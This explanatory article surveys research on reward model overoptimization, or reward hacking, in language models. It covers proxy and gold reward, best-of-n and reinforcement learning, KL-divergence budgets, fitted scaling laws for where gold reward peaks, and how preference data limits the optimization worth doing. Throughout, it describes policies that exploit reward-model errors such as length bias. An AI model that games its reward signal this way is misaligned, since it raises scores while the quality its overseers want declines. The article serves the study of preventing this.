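# Early stopping against gold reward when the overoptimization point differs across tasks

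## What are proxy reward, gold reward and the overoptimization point?

Developers often improve a language model by optimizing it against a reward model, a second model whose score estimates how much people would like a response. Moderate optimization usually raises both the score and the real quality of the responses. Further optimization can keep raising the score while quality falls. Researchers call this later stage overoptimization, or reward hacking. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means ending optimization near the point where quality is highest. That point differs across tasks, which makes it hard to choose one setting for a model that does many kinds of work.

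### The reward model as a proxy

A reward model learns from comparisons. A person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the model learns to predict the choice. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y, and trained it to minimize the average of

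−log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people choose one over the other, following the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the scores are equal, each response has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. If one response leads by one point, its predicted chance is 73%, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Only differences between responses to the same prompt enter the formula, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

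A reward model can be about as reliable as a person on average and still have exploitable faults. Stiennon and colleagues tested two reward models on news articles, which were not in their training data. The larger model agreed with labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary while also shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher in only 62.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for human judges. Stiennon and colleagues attributed such imperfections to the model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons used to train it.

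Proxy reward is the score that the optimization uses. Gold reward, or true reward, is the quality that the developers want. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes gold reward as often latent, meaning that it can't be observed directly. A gap between the two rewards is not always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so the top-scored response is still the best choice. The harmful errors are those that lift poor responses to the top of the ranking.

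Some tasks need no learned proxy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) contrasts reward models with verifiable rewards, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on code, and the policy gets reward only for correct work. This suits problems that are easy to check, but no such program exists for advice, explanation and most writing.

### Two ways of optimizing

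Best-of-n selection uses the language model unchanged. The model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The number n is the budget. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the default recipe for improving responses at serving time, since it needs no training and the model can generate the responses in parallel.

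Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In this setting the model is usually called the policy, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference policy is the model before optimization. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many steps, the policy can reach responses that the reference policy would almost never have produced. Best-of-n cannot go as far, because it only selects among responses sampled from the reference policy.

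Both methods are subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The idea goes back to work in economics and social science in the 1960s and 1970s. Khalaf and colleagues explain its effect on best-of-n by the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to be the one who most overestimated the item. Similarly, the response with the highest proxy reward is more likely than the others to have been overrated by the reward model, and the risk grows with n. Long answers are a typical case. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model will keep favoring longer answers even at lengths where they are no longer better.

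### What stands in for true quality

The direct way to measure gold reward is to ask people, as Stiennon and colleagues did. They optimized several policies to different degrees against one reward model and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

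Repeating this across dozens of settings would be too expensive, since the training comparisons alone had taken thousands of labeler hours. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled pairs of responses to train proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then scored the responses produced by optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. This design is cheap and provides a gold score for any response, but the gold model is only a model of preferences. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what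 people actually intend.

Tasks with an answer checker avoid that problem. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took prompts from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from each of four language models and marked every response right or wrong using unit tests or text matching. Anyone can then compute, for every n up to 32, how often the response a reward model scores highest among n is correct. Gold reward here means only correctness, on the assumption that expert readers would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

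For open-ended tasks, experimenters have used a judge model, a strong language model that grades responses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions. Their proxy was a cheap judge that scored responses against a written list of criteria, rather than a reward model trained on comparisons. A stronger judge from another developer supplied the gold score. It cost about 20 times as much, so they ran it only every 20 training steps. They acknowledge that this judge is not ground truth, and they don't interpret the size of the gap between the two scores. They rely instead on the direction of the curves, because a fixed bias in the judge would shift the gold curve up or down but could not make it fall while the proxy curve rises. They also acknowledge that the gold score could still mislead if the judge's errors change as the policy changes.

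### Measuring the amount of optimization

Locating the point where quality peaks requires a measure of how much optimization has taken place. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. To compute it, one samples responses from the optimized policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

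For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy depends only on how the responses rank. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over best-of-n responses. The average of log u over these responses is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

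| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average share of responses that the winner outscores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

KL divergence grows slowly with n. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds only 2.3 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives 10 nats as roughly the distance that reinforcement learning had typically covered, in settings such as summarization, before the true objective began to fall. That figure can't be converted into a safe value of n, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing the methods with each other.

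The formula assumes that no two draws tie, whether because the reward model gives different responses equal scores or because the policy produces the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that when ties can occur, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also proved that if no response has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and no response likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for paragraphs of prose at ordinary values of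 n, but it can be badly off for one-word answers.

### The peak, and two reasons to stop

As optimization increases, gold reward typically rises, flattens and then declines, while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted simple equations to these curves, using the square root of the KL divergence to measure optimization. The peak, or overoptimization point, is the amount of optimization at which gold reward is highest. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, but the gold score was lower than at step 240.

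Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possibilities: gold reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. If it falls steadily, the best budget is n = 1, which means no selection. If it is still rising at n = 32, the largest budget tested, the peak may be at 50 or 5,000, or there may be no peak.

Early stopping means choosing the training checkpoint, or the value of n, at or near the peak in gold reward. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning can work similarly; in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, its effect on gold reward was equivalent to stopping early. Both methods require locating the peak, and the proxy reward can't be used for this because it rises on both sides of the peak.

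A separate line of research uses similar terms for stopping rules that save compute. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) stops sampling once another response is unlikely to raise the reward enough to justify the compute. The method matched the reward of a fixed best-of-n budget with 15–35% fewer responses. *BEACON* (2025) applies a Bayesian version of this rule, learning the distribution of rewards as it samples. Both methods treat the reward model's score as accurate. If extra responses took no compute, such rules would keep sampling past the peak in gold reward, so stopping to protect quality would still be worthwhile.

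### One budget for two tasks

Suppose a team runs an assistant with best-of-n selection. The team collects a few hundred chat prompts and pays people to rate the replies at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. The ratings are highest at n = 16, so the team fixes n there. Some months later, the assistant starts to serve code prompts, and the team keeps the same reward model and the same n.

By the formula, 16 draws are about 1.84 nats of optimization on either kind of prompt. The average proxy reward of the chosen response also rises with n on both, because adding draws can't lower the maximum. The team's monitoring therefore looks healthy whether or not the programs work. Gui and colleagues found one reward model whose best budget on a set of coding problems was n = 2. With a reward model like that, the team takes eight times as many draws as it should and gets fewer correct programs.

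Tuning n on a mixture of chat and code might not reveal the problem, because the average can hide losses on one behind gains on the other. A team could also make the opposite mistake by tuning on code and then serving chat. It would stop at two draws and miss whatever the other fourteen would have added.

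## Where does gold reward peak according to the measured scaling laws?

Whether chat and code can share one budget depends on where gold reward peaks for each. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of the peak, and most later studies have used their design, their equations or both. They found that two fitted numbers were enough to locate the peak, and that these numbers depended heavily on the reward model, while the size of the policy hardly changed the peak. But their fits average over one broad mixture of prompts, and the few later fits use other training methods and other measures of quality. None of these fits measures how far the peak moves between tasks.

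### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used the prompts and models of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The prompts covered many kinds of language tasks. The policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model already trained on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of these labeled pairs and kept 10,000 for testing.

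These labels were cleaner than human ones. The response with the higher gold score won every comparison, however small the margin, whereas people often disagree about close cases. Gao and colleagues had tried drawing the labels at random, so that either response in a close pair could win, but the results were noisier and they dropped the idea.

They then optimized the policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, without a KL divergence penalty. They shifted the gold scores so that the reference policy averaged zero and rescaled them to have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

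For best-of-n, one large pool of N responses per prompt is enough to estimate the gold reward curve for every n up to N. If the responses are sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, the i-th response has the highest proxy reward in a random draw of n when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 come from the i − 1 responses below it. The probability of this is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected gold reward at n is the sum of the gold scores, each weighted by its probability.

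### The two equations

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. The curves for the two methods had different shapes:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning have different fitted values of α and β, even when the reward model is the same.

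The researchers didn't derive either equation from a theory; they tried various forms on their curves and kept the ones that worked best. They chose the best-of-n equation using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions then matched the data from a later experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the equation to the early part of each curve and compared its extrapolation with the rest. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-n result because they had already seen full curves when they chose the form.

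The reinforcement learning equation also has a known flaw, which is that its slope is infinite at d = 0. This would mean that the first bit of training improves responses infinitely fast, so any peak the equation predicts at a very low KL divergence is somewhat suspect. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but Gao and colleagues found that the corrected version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small γ, where a power law is nearly the same as the logarithmic form, so they kept the simpler equation.

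They found no satisfactory equation for proxy reward. It rises roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fits it badly, and their extrapolations underestimated it at high KL divergence. The laws that fit well therefore describe gold reward, and fitting them requires gold scores.

### Locating the peak

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

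d* = α/(2β).

Putting this back into the equation gives a height of α²/(4β). The KL divergence at the peak is d* squared, or α²/(4β²).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β(log d + 1). Setting it to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point α − β log d* equals β, which makes the height βd*.

In Gao and colleagues' paper, the caption of a plot of maximum best-of-n scores mistakenly gives the maximum as α/(2β), which is the peak's location. The peak's height is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 and its height is 1. Doubling both coefficients doubles the height but leaves the peak at d = 2.

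In both equations, the location of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β. Changing the scale of the gold score, say from 10 points to 100, multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, so it doesn't affect when to stop. Two tasks with the same ratio share a stopping point even if optimization helps one far more than the other.

| α/β | Best-of-n: KL at peak (nats) | Best-of-n: n at peak | Reinforcement learning: KL at peak (nats) |
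|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 12 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 25 | 54.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 147 | 403 |

These values are calculated from the formulas, not measured. Because the coefficients come from separate fits, a row does not describe one reward model under two methods. The best-of-n peak grows with the square of α/β, while the reinforcement learning peak grows exponentially with it. Raising α/β from 2 to 3 moves the best-of-n peak from 1 nat to 2.25 and the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 nats to 54.6.

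Errors in estimating the ratio grow in the same way. Suppose the true ratio is 3 and a team estimates it as 3.3. With best-of-n, the team would aim for 2.7 nats instead of 2.25, an overshoot of 21%. With reinforcement learning, it would aim for 99 nats instead of 55, an overshoot of 82%.

Developers usually set a number of draws or training steps, and the peaks compare differently in those units. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In reinforcement learning, raising the ratio from 2 to 3 multiplies d* by e, which means training for about 2.7 times as long. For best-of-n, the same change raises the best n from 6 to 25. The best-of-n peak therefore moves little in nats but a lot in draws, and a budget copied from one task to another can be badly wrong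 with either method.

### Reward-model size and preference data

To study the effect of proxy reward model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every size, and only β changed, falling approximately with the logarithm of the parameter count.

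With α fixed, a lower β moves the reinforcement learning peak to a larger KL divergence and a higher gold reward. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the KL divergence at the peak rises from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and the gold reward there rises by about a third. A team that switches to a larger reward model but keeps its old stopping point will probably stop too early. Developers can also use the smooth trend to predict the peak for a reward model size they have not trained, provided the prompts and training data stay the same.

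Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger reward models also helped in a very different setup. Their proxies were language models that read two short stories and picked the better one, and the policy was trained on these verdicts. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories. Among proxies that answered without reasoning first, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 145 points in peak gold rating, and a lead of 145 points means winning about 70% of comparisons. The gain continued for proxies larger than the policy. These results concern the height of the peak and give little evidence about its location. Most of the best runs peaked between steps 420 and 460, and the record ended around step 460, so gold reward might have kept rising.

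With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance. Beyond that, proxies of every size improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. More data also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β followed a clean trend only with model size, not with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a scaling law for preference data.

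Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out data was 0.686, and after four passes it was 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, lowered it to 0.655. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicted some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the setup.

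*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also reports an earlier peak with a smaller preference dataset. A proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, was less accurate than one trained on the larger UltraFeedback dataset, and overoptimization under PPO began sooner. The two datasets also contain different prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the prompts.

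Two reward models trained with the same recipe can need different stopping points, and their losses on held-out comparisons may not predict the difference. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on identical data, varying only the random initialization and the order of the examples. Under best-of-n, the model with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. The losses were close together, so this result doesn't refute a relationship between loss and robustness over a wider range. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss would be equally robust, whatever combination of size and data had produced it, and they found weak evidence for this.

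Developers can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons during optimization and retraining the reward model. Suppose a team does this k times, covering an equal share of the distance d in each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' equation implies a gold reward of d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak then lies k times as far out in d and k² times as far in KL divergence, so four rounds would multiply the KL divergence at the peak by 16. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they note that it must fail once the rounds become short enough.

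### Policy size

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized both against a 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both policies. These results don't support the expectation that a larger policy would exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner.

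They offer one possible explanation, based on some researchers' view of reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the reference policy supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. On this view, a larger policy may simply have a better prior because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately. It would perform better at the start, but the reward model and its errors would affect it in the same way. This remains a hypothesis, and two policy sizes provide limited evidence. In a summary of the paper posted online, the user leogao calls the evidence "very preliminary".

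Policies whose gold reward peaks at the same KL divergence can reach that peak at different training steps. The 6-billion-parameter policy's KL divergence grew less over the same number of steps, so stopping both policies at step 1,000, for instance, would leave them at different points on the curve.

This distinction matters when comparing the result with that of Raychev and colleagues, who found a clear effect of policy size in some of their runs. With a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned before each verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its gold peak around step 130, the 4-billion one peaked around step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded steps. The largest policy did not peak early with a proxy of the same size that answered directly, reaching its peak only at step 450. However, Raychev and colleagues measured these peaks in steps and ran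 each configuration only once. If the largest policy's KL divergence grew faster per step, its early peak could be consistent with the finding of Gao and colleagues.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the reverse pattern for methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. Their smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimize almost at once, while the one with 6.9 billion was more resistant. In these methods the policy's own probabilities act as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The result fits what Gao and colleagues found for reward-model size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of policy size.

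### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve responses and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate.

Some of that movement has nothing to do with reward. During training, a policy might come to prefer one synonym over another, which increases KL divergence but may not change either the proxy or the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, whether or not the movement exploited the reward model.

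When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. Proxy reward also has a drawback as a common measure, because each reward model has its own scale.

Even two KL divergences reported for reinforcement learning may not be comparable if different teams estimated them differently. The direct estimate, an average of log probability ratios, is noisy and can be negative, so Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of each log ratio instead. The two estimates agree when the policies are similar but can differ widely later in training. If the log ratio were 10 for every response, the KL divergence would be 10 nats, but the second estimate would be 50. A team that took its stopping point from a published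 curve would need to use the same estimator.

### Replications and refits

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences from AlpacaFarm. Reward-model size and data had similar effects to those in the original. But with clean labels, they could hardly see any overoptimization under best-of-n, even at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. If the best-of-n equation applied there, a peak beyond that point would require an α/β of at least 5.8.

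Coste and colleagues saw gold reward decline when they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. This suggests that Gao and colleagues, who used clean labels, may have found a later peak than they would have with human labels. A late peak also takes a lot of compute to find. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

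Rafailov and colleagues tested the reinforcement learning equation on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for gold reward. They trained policies of three sizes with three direct methods, each at seven strengths of regularization. The equation had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about as well as the equation.

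Two curves with the same peak can be hard to tell apart near it but diverge further out. The quadratic returns to the reference policy's level at twice d*, while the logarithmic curve does so at 2.7 times d*. A fit can therefore locate a peak fairly reliably if it lies inside the data, but the estimate of a peak beyond the data depends on the assumed equation. Only the quadratic, which is the best-of-n form, has passed a test on data collected after it was chosen.

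More recent work has reused parts of the approach without producing comparable coefficients. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated retraining of the reward model, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and AlpacaFarm prompts, and plots gold reward against KL divergence. *RePO* (2025) fits the reinforcement learning equation to a method that has no reference policy, and therefore no KL divergence to measure. It instead uses the average margin by which the policy favors preferred responses, with GPT-4's judgments as gold reward. Its α and β have different units from the originals, so they can't be converted into a KL budget. Raychev and colleagues did not report a fitted KL curve because their stored KL values had been smoothed in a way they could not fully reconstruct.

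### One curve for many tasks

Gao and colleagues averaged gold reward over all their prompts before fitting the equations, and did not report separate coefficients for summarization, question answering or any other kind of instruction. They mention in a footnote that results looked "visually similar" in WebGPT, where a model answers questions by searching the web, but they give no coefficients for it. Curves that look similar can still peak at different points, since every best-of-n curve with positive coefficients rises and falls in the same way.

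The good fit of the average doesn't show that the tasks share a peak either. Both equations are linear in α and β, so if every task follows the best-of-n equation with its own coefficients, the average over tasks follows it exactly, with the average α and β. Suppose α is 1 for two equally common tasks, and β is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The first peaks at 1 nat, or about 6 draws, and the second at 4 nats, or about 147 draws. Their average has a β of 0.375 and peaks at 1.8 nats, or about 15 draws. The average fits the equation perfectly, but stopping at its peak would use too many draws for the first task and far too few for the second.

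The later studies don't fill this gap. Rafailov and colleagues also saw gold reward rise and then fall when they trained a different model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, but they published no coefficients to compare with those for summarization. Aouad and colleagues evaluated their proxies on a mixture that included code and mathematics, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, but averaged the results over the whole mixture. Raychev and colleagues trained their proxies only for creative writing and say they did not systematically test other areas, including safety, helpfulness, mathematics and code.

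## How much optimization does a given amount of preference data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of preference data, but Aouad and colleagues have since derived one. In their model, the amount of optimization worth doing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons that are relevant to the prompt. This suggests optimizing less on tasks that the preference data barely covers. Their theory explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls.

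### A simplified model of reward optimization

Aouad and colleagues imagine a large, fixed collection of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible, meaning it is a candidate answer, with probability p. So p is also the average share of the collection that is admissible for a prompt.

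The preference data consists of M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. Whoever collects the data picks the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up later. The reference policy chooses among the admissible responses with no information about their rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The optimized policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy must be at most K.

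The gain is the optimized policy's average gold reward minus μ. Aouad and colleagues proved that for every policy

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

K limits how far the policy can move, and log(1 + 2pM) limits how much it can learn from the data. The smaller of the two determines the maximum gain. With 10,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, for example, the second limit is 5.3 nats, so the gain can't exceed 3.3 standard deviations however large K is.

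### Why both limits hold

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality in information theory. Take any quantity f that depends on the outcome. Its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution, plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Here the first distribution comes from the optimized policy and the second from the reference policy. The proof has three steps:

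1. Let R be the gold reward of the chosen response, and let f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t. Under the optimized policy, the average of f is t times the gain.
2. The reference policy ignores rewards, so under it R is normally distributed and the average of e^f is at most exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality then becomes t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
3. This holds for every t, so we can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

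Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, this ceiling is linear in d. The best-of-n equation of Gao and colleagues is also approximately linear when d is small.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Any other response has an expected reward of μ even given all the data, so choosing it adds nothing on average. The gain has to come from responses that are both admissible and part of some comparison, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even given their exact gold rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the highest. The highest of k independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log k) on average. The number of candidates here is random, and allowing for that gives an average gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

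This second argument assumes that the policy has perfect information about every compared response, so the limit holds however the reward model is trained and whether or not the labels are noisy.

To see how close a policy can get to the upper bound, Aouad and colleagues built a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The policy draws a random group of about e^K admissible responses from this ranking and picks the best. For large K and M, its gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The data term is smaller than in the upper bound because fully ranking each response takes many comparisons.

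Aouad and colleagues say the two bounds are within a factor of √2 of each other. That is right if p stays fixed while M becomes very large, but the gap is wider when p is small. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the data term is 8.7 nats in the upper bound and 2.0 in the construction. The theory is therefore a better guide to how the budget should grow than to how large it should be.

### What the law suggests for different tasks

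Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). With a smaller K, the policy misses some of the gain the data could support, and with a larger one it risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, KL divergence is close to log n − 1 when n is large, so n should grow in proportion to pM. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore support ten times as many draws, which adds about 2.3 nats of KL divergence.

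If p differs between tasks, the supported budget differs too. The following values come from the upper bound with M = 300,000:

| Admissible share p | Budget at which the data limit takes over (nats) | Equivalent n | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0 | 163,000 | 4.7σ |
| 1% | 8.7 | 16,300 | 4.2σ |
| 0.1% | 6.4 | 1,630 | 3.6σ |
| 0.01% | 4.1 | 165 | 2.9σ |

The differences between rows matter more than the absolute values, which could be far too high. Making p 100 times smaller lowers the supported budget by log 100, about 4.6 nats, and divides n by about 100. The highest possible gain falls by only a quarter to a third. A task with poor coverage could therefore still benefit from optimization, but would need a much smaller n.

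This is an inference from the theory. Aouad and colleagues did not vary p in their experiments or fit tasks separately, and they say p is not central to their analysis. But the counting argument extends to tasks quite directly, because it uses p only to count admissible compared responses. If a task has C such responses on average, its data limit is log(1 + C), whatever the size of the whole dataset. Suppose the team with the chat and code assistant has 50,000 comparisons relevant to chat and 500 relevant to code. The supported budget for code would be about 4.6 nats lower than for chat, and collecting another 100,000 chat comparisons would not raise the code budget.

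Relevance is harder to define. Taken literally, p is close to zero for almost any new prompt, because the preference data rarely contains answers to it, and optimization could then achieve nothing. Real reward models do better because they learn general features of good answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore treat p as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes from one prompt to another. It can't be determined by counting the rows in a dataset.

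Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also link coverage to the amount of data needed, using a related model in which an agent can bring about only a few of many possible outcomes in any given situation. They prove a lower bound on the information that a safe reward function must contain. This bound is inversely proportional to the chance that a given outcome is attainable. Similarly, if p falls a hundredfold, keeping pM the same takes a hundred times as many comparisons. They also treat a simple form of generalization, in which whole groups of outcomes share one reward. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching the group, which can be much higher than the chance of reaching any single outcome in it.

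### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with M on English prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model judged them in 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved at any n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats.

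They fitted four curves to the results from ten dataset sizes, each with two free parameters. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, the share of the variation that each curve explained (R²) was:

| Form of growth | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish log M from √(log M), the form the theory predicts. The latter fit significantly better for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with clean labels. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fit very slightly better.

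The two forms are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) departs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. The practical difference is also small. Under log M, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds as much gold reward as going from 3,000 to 30,000, while under √(log M) it adds about 11% less.

The pattern held under two changes to the setup. In one, the researchers drew labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The square-root form still explained 95–96% of the variation. In the other, they approximated the best policy under a KL penalty by replacing best-of-n with exponential tilting, which keeps all 8,192 responses but gives each a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy reward. But tilting only reweights responses that the reference policy generated, so it doesn't test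 what happens when training causes a policy to produce new ones. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

The main limitation for choosing a stopping point is that all these fits describe the height of the peak, not the budget at which it occurs, so the rule that K should grow like log(pM) remains a theoretical prediction. The experiments also increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the amount of data and its coverage grew together. A team that collected 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts might see much less benefit.

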